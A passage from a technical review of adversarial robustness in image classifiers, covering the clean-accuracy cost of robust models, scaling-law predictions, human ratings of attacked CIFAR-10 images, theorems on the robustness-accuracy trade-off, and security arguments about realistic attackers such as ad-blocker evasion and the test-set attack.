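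The highest ImageNet result among these sources is also missing from the leaderboard. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion web images. To reduce the computation, they used shrunken images and weak attacks for most of the training, then larger images and stronger attacks for a short phase. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, a gap of 12.9 points. The best earlier model in their comparison had 59.6% robust accuracy. They saw no sign that the gains from larger networks and datasets were levelling off.

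### The accuracy cost across 186 models

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy without giving a standard model's accuracy on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards.

The measured gap depends on which standard model the robust one is compared with. Bunzel used the best and the median standard models from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results, as well as a standard model with the same architecture as each robust one. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

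| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Against the best standard model | Against the median standard model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

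Comparing each robust model with the best standard model up to its own year changed the averages by at most about 0.1 points. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.37% by 2019, so later models had little room to improve on it.

No robust model matched the best standard model on any of the four leaderboards. However, the comparison puts robust models at a disadvantage, because the best standard models often had far more training data. The best standard model on ImageNet is CoCa, with 91.0%, which was pretrained on billions of web images, whereas 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional data. Bunzel also reports results for standard models that the website labels as using no extra data. The top ImageNet score among them is still 91.0%, so the labels appear to omit CoCa's extra data.

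Matching the architecture comes closer to measuring how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. But only 90 of the 184 matches are exact. For the other 94, Bunzel found no published accuracy and substituted a related architecture. For example, a WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, which many of the most robust models use.

For CIFAR-100, this substitution seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. The accuracy losses that Bunzel gives for WideResNet-70-16 models on CIFAR-100 imply a standard accuracy of 95.34%, the figure listed for the substitute on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 figure for a comparable network, WideResNet-28-10, is 80.75%. The average of 17.5 points is therefore too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, though it is based on only ten models.

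Robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to. ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2020 had an average clean accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 91.4% for those from 2024. On ImageNet, the average rose from 60.3% to 77.4% over the same years. A few recent robust models have slightly higher clean accuracy than their matched standard models, by at most 0.4 points.

A drop of a few percentage points in accuracy can still mean many more mistakes. The best standard CIFAR-10 model, at 99.5% accuracy, misclassifies 50 of the 10,000 test images, while the leading robust network misclassifies 632. Bunzel argues that an organisation needs this comparison before it adopts a robust model, since it might accept a loss of two points in exchange for protection but not a loss of ten.

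### What scaling laws predict

More data and larger networks have driven much of the progress on CIFAR-10, so Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much more progress further scaling could bring. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each network almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings. They measured image quality by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and equals zero for a perfect match. FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best. The project took more than 230 training runs.

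They then fitted three kinds of formula. The simplest follows the lowest loss reached at each computing budget and has to be fitted separately for each image quality. The main one includes quality as a variable. For perfect images it becomes

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 stays constant.

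The researchers fitted a straight line to their trained networks to convert loss (L) into accuracy under PGD: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, so they predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

With real generators, the accuracy ceiling is lower. At an FID of 1.65, the constant term rises to about 0.56, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. The leading network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million generated images. The formula gives it a size term of about 0.06 and a data term of about 0.08, for a total predicted loss of about 0.70. About four fifths of that loss would remain even with unlimited weights and unlimited images of the same quality.

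The third formula accounts for overfitting to poor images. For perfect images its constant is 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of about 87%. Both estimates extrapolate the straight line well beyond the networks used to fit it, none of which came close to 85%.

According to the formulas, the 2023 record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of training it had received. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it scored 71.59%, about one point higher than the 2023 network. Their 73.71% network used more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

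One estimate is that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. That is roughly a billion times the computation behind the current record, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The exact figure means little, because the estimated human accuracy is almost at the maximum of the curve of accuracy against computation. The curve is so flat there that moving the target by one percentage point would change the required computation by a factor of hundreds or more.

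A scaling law also describes only one training recipe, here TRADES with WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the record with fewer weights and with 50 million distinct generated images of slightly lower quality, instead of 300 million. The prediction is good evidence that enlarging the 2024 recipe will not solve the problem, but much weaker evidence about what other designs could achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for better algorithms and architectures.

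### How people do on the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% makes sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such images among the successful attacks on their network. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including the 632 it misclassified without any attack.

Three people classified the attacked versions of these images and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater. The people then classified the originals. On average they were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions, and each was at least 21% less accurate.

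The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had added features of another class. The remaining invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

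The weaker attacks used in training can have the same effect. In one example, ten steps of PGD changed a picture of a horse so that people could take it for a dog. Adversarial training would still label the picture "horse", so the network may learn some wrong labels.

To compare the network with people, the researchers took the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly and added the average number that the people got right.

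| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Distance (points) | 16.8 | 17.0 |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score and the human score by about the same amount. The network therefore gets closer to a perfect score, but the gap between it and people stays about the same. Bartoldson and colleagues nevertheless present the corrected scores as a more optimistic view of progress towards human-level robustness.

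The human figures are rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and with so few people, a different group could easily have produced a count other than 727. The 90.46% estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that people would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody rated. The raters misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered originals they saw, although those were probably harder than average. If people misclassified 2% of the unrated images, the estimate would fall to about 89%.

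The comparison also favours people, because the attacks targeted the network. As the paper acknowledges, the estimate does not show how people would do against perturbations designed to fool them. GPT-4 had the same advantage, since nobody had attacked it directly. It classified 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, which would give it 85.31% by the same calculation.

Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human estimate of 90.46% is close to the predicted ceiling of about 90%, and suggest that invalid images explain both. The match may be partly luck, since one of their own formulas gives a ceiling nearer 87% and the human figure depends on 7,371 unchecked images. The invalid images are stronger evidence, because they show that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what people see in some CIFAR-10 pictures.

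## Whether the gap is unavoidable

Robust models have so far been less accurate on ordinary images than the best standard models. Better training might close this gap, or it might be unavoidable for this task. Researchers have proved theorems that support each possibility, but every theorem depends on assumptions that photographs may not satisfy.

The idea that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy began with an observation by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018). In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, they attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On the curve they fitted, the ℓ∞ size of the change falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. They suggested that a classifier has to be sensitive to small differences to tell similar dog breeds apart, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. But these were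 standard models designed only for accuracy, so the pattern shows only that accuracy does not bring robustness with it, not that the two conflict.

### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which they could prove a conflict. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

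- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount η in the direction of the label.

(Tramèr and Boneh's task for comparing norms has the same ingredients.)

With p = 0.95, d = 3,600 and η = 0.05, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 52% of the time. The average of all 3,600 has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.017, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

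An ℓ∞ attacker can again reverse the weak features but not the strong one. With a budget of 2η, here 0.10, the attacker shifts the mean of every weak feature from 0.05 on the correct side to 0.05 on the wrong side, so the sign of their average is right only about 0.1% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

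pδ/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy, δ is 0.01 and the cap is 19%. The cap rises to 38% at 98% clean accuracy, 76% at 96% and 95% at 95%.

The 19% follows from counting. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of the data, so it must classify at least four fifths of these inputs correctly. It gives the same answers on the attacked inputs that look like them, so it misclassifies at least four fifths of those. These attacked inputs are 95% of the total, and the classifier gets at most one fifth of them right, which gives 19%. To reach this figure, it must make all its permitted errors on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is wrong, and it then gets the other 5% of attacked inputs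 wrong.

More data cannot help, because the theorem is about the distribution itself. However, the unavoidable loss of accuracy is small. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, so it has no robustness gap and loses less than five points of accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove how the training method affects the accuracy of a standard type of linear classifier. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives accuracy p on both, against any budget below 1.

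### What the model assumes about images

The result depends on p being less than 1. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect accuracy under attack. For photographs, the assumption means that in some pictures, every feature that survives a small perturbation points to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. People seem to be a counterexample, but the researchers reply that people do worse than machines on certain benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile cues that people ignore.

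The budget also has to be large enough to move each weak feature from one class's average to the other's. In the example, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 instead of 0.10 could only lower the average of the weak features from 0.05 to 0.03. Its sign would still be right about 96% of the time, so a classifier could use the weak features and remain robust.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for signs of the same structure in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight to pixels weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a threshold. A classifier trained on only the most informative pixels was robust without adversarial training. Adding more pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

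They also varied the amount of training data. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. The model would predict this if the loss of accuracy were permanent, but the result is also compatible with a loss that shrinks again once there is far more data.

### Predictive but fragile features

Much of the same team then tested whether photographs contain features like the weak ones in the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

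Their main experiment trains a classifier on images in which only the non-robust features match the labels:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick another class t.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network answer t.
4. Label the perturbed image t. To a person it still looks like the original, so the label seems wrong.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

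They chose t in two ways. With random targets, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its new label. With fixed targets, each class receives the label of one particular other class, so the visible content is misleading. A network that learned the shape of a frog from the fixed-target images would give frogs the wrong label on the test.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
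|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones such as dogs, birds and insects. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new networks had therefore learned something from the perturbations that also helps classify unperturbed photographs.

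In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the original's label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, had good clean accuracy and some robustness.

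The same fragile features would explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with fixed targets. Transferred attacks most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from those images.

None of this proves that robustness must reduce accuracy. Accuracy must fall only if the fragile features carry information that the robust ones lack. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training produces a fragile one, while robust training produces one with perfect standard and robust accuracy.

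### Objections to the experiment

The perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images using only provably robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test images, so leakage explains a good part of the 63.3% total. (Goh gives the total as 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure.) With fixed targets, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result for fixed targets is the stronger evidence.

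Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained ten extra networks and designed an attack that fools the target network while keeping the extra ones correct. Under ℓ∞ at 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. Only 0.8% of its targeted examples also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the training experiment with fixed targets, training on PGD examples gave 23.7% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 2.5% for his own examples.

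Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile features. Each image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one epoch. Once it had memorised the wrong labels, it failed on almost all test images under changes of up to 0.01, so its fragility came entirely from overfitting.

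In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed only that such features exist, so fixing a network's other faults would not be enough. Nakkiran's results do not contradict this narrower claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit useful features from those that do not, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs".

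A later objection concerns what "useful" means. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built image sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them in several ways. Some of these methods need no labels, such as learning to match two altered copies of the same picture. The table shows each network's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as a share of the accuracy reached by training on natural images.

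| Training method | Non-robust features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 64.5% | 88.0% |
| Matching altered copies of a picture | 7.4% | 77.5% |
| Removing noise from pictures (diffusion) | 14.1% | 86.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. If so, a network trained differently might lose little accuracy without them. They also found that even ordinary training on the images stripped of non-robust features gave limited robustness under AutoAttack. This weakens the evidence that changing the data alone can make a network robust.

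### Image classes are far apart

If two classes came within a perturbation budget of each other, some errors under attack would be unavoidable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

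| Dataset | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Some of the budgets are lower than usual, but even the larger budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet would be less than half the distance between training images in each dataset.

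Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest of all the images in each class, then picks the closest class. Suppose all CIFAR-10 classes are at least 0.212 apart. A picture of a frog is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least 0.212 from every other class. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the frog class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still picks frog. The guarantee holds for any perturbation smaller than half the separation, which is about 27/255 for CIFAR-10.

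Yang and colleagues disagree with Tsipras and colleagues only about which assumption fits photographs. In the task Tsipras and colleagues study, the classes overlap because the weak features can take any value and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes do not overlap in this way.

However, the researchers measured only finite datasets, and they accept that rarer images might lie closer together. The proof also uses a classifier that needs to know every image that could belong to each class, which nobody does. Separation is also a weak condition. Images of random noise with random labels would pass the test, since two of them almost always differ by nearly 1 in some pixel value, yet nobody could learn to classify new ones. The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these datasets, but it does not show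 that a network can learn both.

Human ratings by Bartoldson and colleagues also showed that some CIFAR-10 pictures looked like another class to people after a change of 8/255. Existing photographs of dogs may all be far from a given picture of a horse, but other possible pictures that people would call dogs are closer. A model that agreed with people on the altered pictures would lose robust accuracy as researchers currently score it, which limits the score such a model can reach.

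### Why training does not find the robust classifier

In Yang and colleagues' tests of existing methods, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under PGD but only 44% of the test images. The network had the capacity to be robust on its training images, but much of that robustness did not extend to new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered robust accuracy.

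A shortage of data would explain this pattern, and in that case the loss of accuracy would not be permanent. Schmidt and colleagues found a task on which robustness requires about √d times as many examples, whatever the learning algorithm. The task is too simple to give an exact figure for photographs, but adding generated images to the training data has raised both clean and robust accuracy, as the finding would suggest.

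Networks may also be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study the Lipschitz constant of a model's score, which is the fastest rate at which the score can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. If the constant is small, a clear score cannot change sign near the image. They prove a lower bound on the constant for any model that fits noisy labels too closely. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit numbers:

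Lipschitz constant ≥ (g/512) · √(n·d/(c·Q))

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each. Q grows with the number of adjustable weights, and g is how far the training error falls below the noise in the labels. The constant c describes how the inputs are distributed.

Q has to grow in proportion to n·d to keep the bound from rising. For CIFAR-10 that product is about 154 million, but a network can memorise the 50,000 labels with a number of weights closer to n. A network can therefore fit its training data perfectly but have too few weights to fit it smoothly.

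The law assumes that some labels are unpredictable and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Photographs vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, so they may not meet this condition with d = 3,072. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to cases where such assumptions fail. The proven constants also make the bound too weak to matter at this scale. With g = 0.7, c = 1 and Q equal to a million, the bound for CIFAR-10 is about 0.017, but a score that goes from −1 to +1 between two images ten units apart needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.2. The law is evidence about how the required size grows, but it doesn't estimate the size a CIFAR-10 network needs or guarantee that a large enough network will be robust.

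Even with enough data and weights, training might produce the wrong classifier. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) attribute the loss of clean accuracy to learning from finite data. They prove that robust self-training, the method Carmon and colleagues used to learn from unlabelled photographs, eliminates this loss in linear regression without noise, but the proof does not extend to deep networks.

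Raghunathan and colleagues also describe a result for small perturbations in which the accuracy gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. This could explain why more data made the gap appear in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, while far more data later reduced it on CIFAR-10.

There may also be a computational obstacle. Bubeck and others constructed a task, cited by Yang and colleagues, in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but is much harder to find than one that is only accurate. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs is such a task.

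On present evidence, a large accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. The only proofs that it must exist assume overlapping classes, and the measured loss has fallen as researchers added data. A small loss may still be permanent, and some robust accuracy may be lost when the perturbation budget is large enough to change what people see.

### Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

Another group of theorems concerns the robustness gap itself. In a space with many dimensions, even rare errors can lie close to almost every point. Suppose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of σ in each of 3,072 directions, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. At least half of all inputs are then within an ℓ2 distance of 2.3σ of an error, while a typical input is about 55σ from the centre. If the classifier gets only one input in a million wrong, the distance of 2.3σ increases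 only to about 4.8σ.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reviews several such results, which variously attribute adversarial examples to the number of pixels, the dimension of the data or the existence of any test error at all. These arguments assume that inputs spread out over many dimensions, which is not true of photographs. They also do not easily explain why some networks are much more robust than others on images of the same size. Salvatore and colleagues propose that robustness depends on the dimension of the set of images that a network accepts as belonging to a class.

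### The images that a network accepts

They define this set as all possible images to which the network assigns the class with more than 90% confidence, and sample it as follows:

1. Start from an image of random noise, with every value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Follow the gradient to raise the network's confidence in the chosen class, keeping all values between 0 and 1.
3. Stop when the confidence passes 90%, and keep the image.

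They repeat this up to a million times and measure how widely the resulting images spread. Their main measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2. The ratio equals the number of dimensions when the variance is the same in all of them.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the ratio for a standard network exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

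Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network's set of "cat" images fills nearly the whole space, so any picture of a dog is close to it. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50.

The explanation predicts that more robust networks accept lower-dimensional sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did tend to have lower-dimensional sets, although even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. Random points were also farther from the lower-dimensional sets, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet. If the explanation is right, robustness need not reduce accuracy, because a network could stop accepting noise as a cat without changing its answer on any photograph.

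The link between dimension and distance may come partly from the sampling method. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so by this measure the search barely changed the standard network's samples from the noise they started as. The search has to change the samples more for a robust network, and these changes leave their own pattern, which lowers the ratio. In an experiment with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, a string of gibberish produced about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", which supports this reading.

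The 90% threshold is also hard for robust networks to meet. On ordinary test images, they are typically 60–70% confident even when they are right, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. The threshold therefore excludes many images that a robust network classifies correctly. An attacker only has to make a wrong class the most likely one, even if its confidence is below 90%.

The correlation also doesn't show what makes the networks robust. Lower dimension might do so, as Salvatore and colleagues propose, or adversarial training might produce both the lower dimension and the robustness. Comparing classes within a single network would hold the training constant. A more direct test would be to train networks to accept a lower-dimensional set of images, without using any attacks in training, and then measure their robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was trained with that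 aim.

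## The security argument for requiring robustness

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons to study robustness: to stop an attacker, to find out how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human-level abilities. Papers on defences often cite the need to stop an attacker. As an argument for making robustness a requirement, it has four premises:

1. Someone gains when the model makes a mistake.
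2. That person can alter the model's inputs.
3. A model that fails under small changes cannot withstand that person.
4. The protection is worth the accuracy it costs.

Designers have to check these for each system separately, because a premise that holds for a spam filter may fail for a car.

### Who gains from a mistake

Spammers and malware authors make money whenever a filter lets their work through. Websites and advertising networks lose money to ad blockers, and *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 30% of the 10,000 most popular sites try to evade or detect them. The financial motive is much weaker in the example defence papers use most often, altering a road sign to fool self-driving cars. Carlini and colleagues repeat the example but add in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm such cars.

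An attacker with a motive may also have an easier way to reach the same goal. Gilmer and colleagues consider a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. A teller who compares the transaction with the picture of the cheque will reverse the transaction, so ordinary forgery may be more profitable. Similarly, a driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph. Fake mud would hide the plate from both the software and the reviewer.

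The main example is an attacker who wants cars to crash at a particular junction and targets its stop sign. A subtle pattern on the sign would have to fool the car's model, which may differ from the one the attacker practised on, and work in changing light, from several angles and at several image sizes. The attacker could instead knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning, and improving the classifier would not make a fallen sign visible.

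Wind blows signs over, and some junctions lack signs they should have, so a self-driving car has to handle a missing sign safely even when nobody is attacking it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that designers should accept more mistakes on ordinary signs to make the car resist tiny changes. Their argument is weaker when an attacker wants to go unnoticed, since people would probably report a fallen sign sooner than a faint pattern on one. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that subtle attacks can last longer and are easier to deny, but reply that an attacker who cannot manage a subtle attack can still use a crude one.

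### What attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the model, from the tightest limit to none at all.

| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that people cannot tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered visibly as long as the content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
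| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and human guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| No constraint | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side. They will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of someone's television screen, so the attacker has no reason to keep changes to the video small.

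More than fifty defence papers followed the standard rules, which limit the attacker to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to obey such a limit, and were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". In many of their cases, the attacker would benefit from a less noticeable attack, but a noticeable one would still work.

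Tramèr and colleagues reply that ad blockers which recognise adverts by their appearance fit the standard rules well. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and study its model in full. The network has to get a particular client's advert past the blocker and can't swap it for one that the model happens to miss. It also doesn't want users to notice anything odd. The researchers fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, with a success rate of 100%. In one demonstration, a Facebook user uploads an altered picture that makes the blocker hide another user's harmless post.

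The rule that changes must be invisible fits this case least well, since an advert with a faint visible pattern would still advertise. But the security argument only requires that attackers can make small changes, not that they must, because a defender has to stop every method that works. The advertising network can make such changes because it controls the pixels of its adverts.

### The test-set attack

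Attackers who can choose their starting input might not need to alter it. They can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack. If the model's error rate is r, this takes 1/r tries on average.

In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Goodfellow considers an attacker with 10,000 tries against a CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong 2% of the time. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries and then keeps submitting that image, so the model's error rate over the whole attack is 99.51%.

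Adversarial training doesn't help against this attack, and makes it slightly easier if it lowers clean accuracy. On average, the attack needs about 16 tries against the leading robust CIFAR-10 network, 19 against RobustBench's standard network and 200 against the best standard model. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should be presumed to make a system less secure, unless its designers show otherwise for a particular threat.

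Better clean accuracy would hardly solve the problem either. To keep the error rate under this attack at 5%, a model would have to make its first mistake only after about 9,500 of the 10,000 tries. That requires an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000, which Goodfellow suspects is unattainable for many tasks because some inputs are truly ambiguous. He argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and recommends models that keep changing after release. His simplest example stores every input and refuses to classify it a second time. He offers this only as an illustration, since an attacker could get around it by adding a little noise to each copy.

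How dangerous the attack is depends on the price of a failed try. Goodfellow contrasts two systems:

- A guard photographs everyone who enters a secure building, and software checks the face against a list. An impostor whom the software rejects may be arrested, so few people can afford to experiment. If attackers can buy the same software, however, they can do their failing at home.
- A website screens uploads for faked images. Attackers can upload hundreds of fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones pass. They need only one, and the site's approval makes it more believable.

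The attack also takes more tries when the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. If mistakes are spread evenly among the classes, the 50 tries become about 500 with ten classes and about 50,000 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, but one subsection explains why he disagrees with its conclusion about test error. He thinks the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method produces a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker who uses it gets an error almost every time from most undefended models.

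Each side is right about a different kind of attacker. An attacker who can use any input that the model gets wrong has little need for perturbations, and will do slightly better against a model that is less accurate on clean inputs because it was trained for robustness. But an attacker who has to get one particular input through, such as a client's advert, can't rely on chance mistakes. A small calculated change may then be the easiest method, and adversarial training makes it harder.

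### When robustness to small changes is necessary

The argument relies on the claim that norm robustness is necessary but not sufficient for security, which Carlini and colleagues support. It is necessary against attackers who can submit any image in the norm ball and can find a harmful change, since any extra freedom can only lower the model's accuracy. White-box tests assume that attackers can find such a change, but Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, leaving little opportunity to search for one.

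In malware detection, a norm ball often doesn't match the changes an attacker can make. A detector converts each program into a list of features, such as the functions it calls, and a norm ball around that list contains many lists that no working program could produce. Attackers have to edit the program itself and keep it running, but they can still succeed. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes an automated attack that took less than two minutes on average to turn a piece of malware into a variant that could evade a hardened detector.

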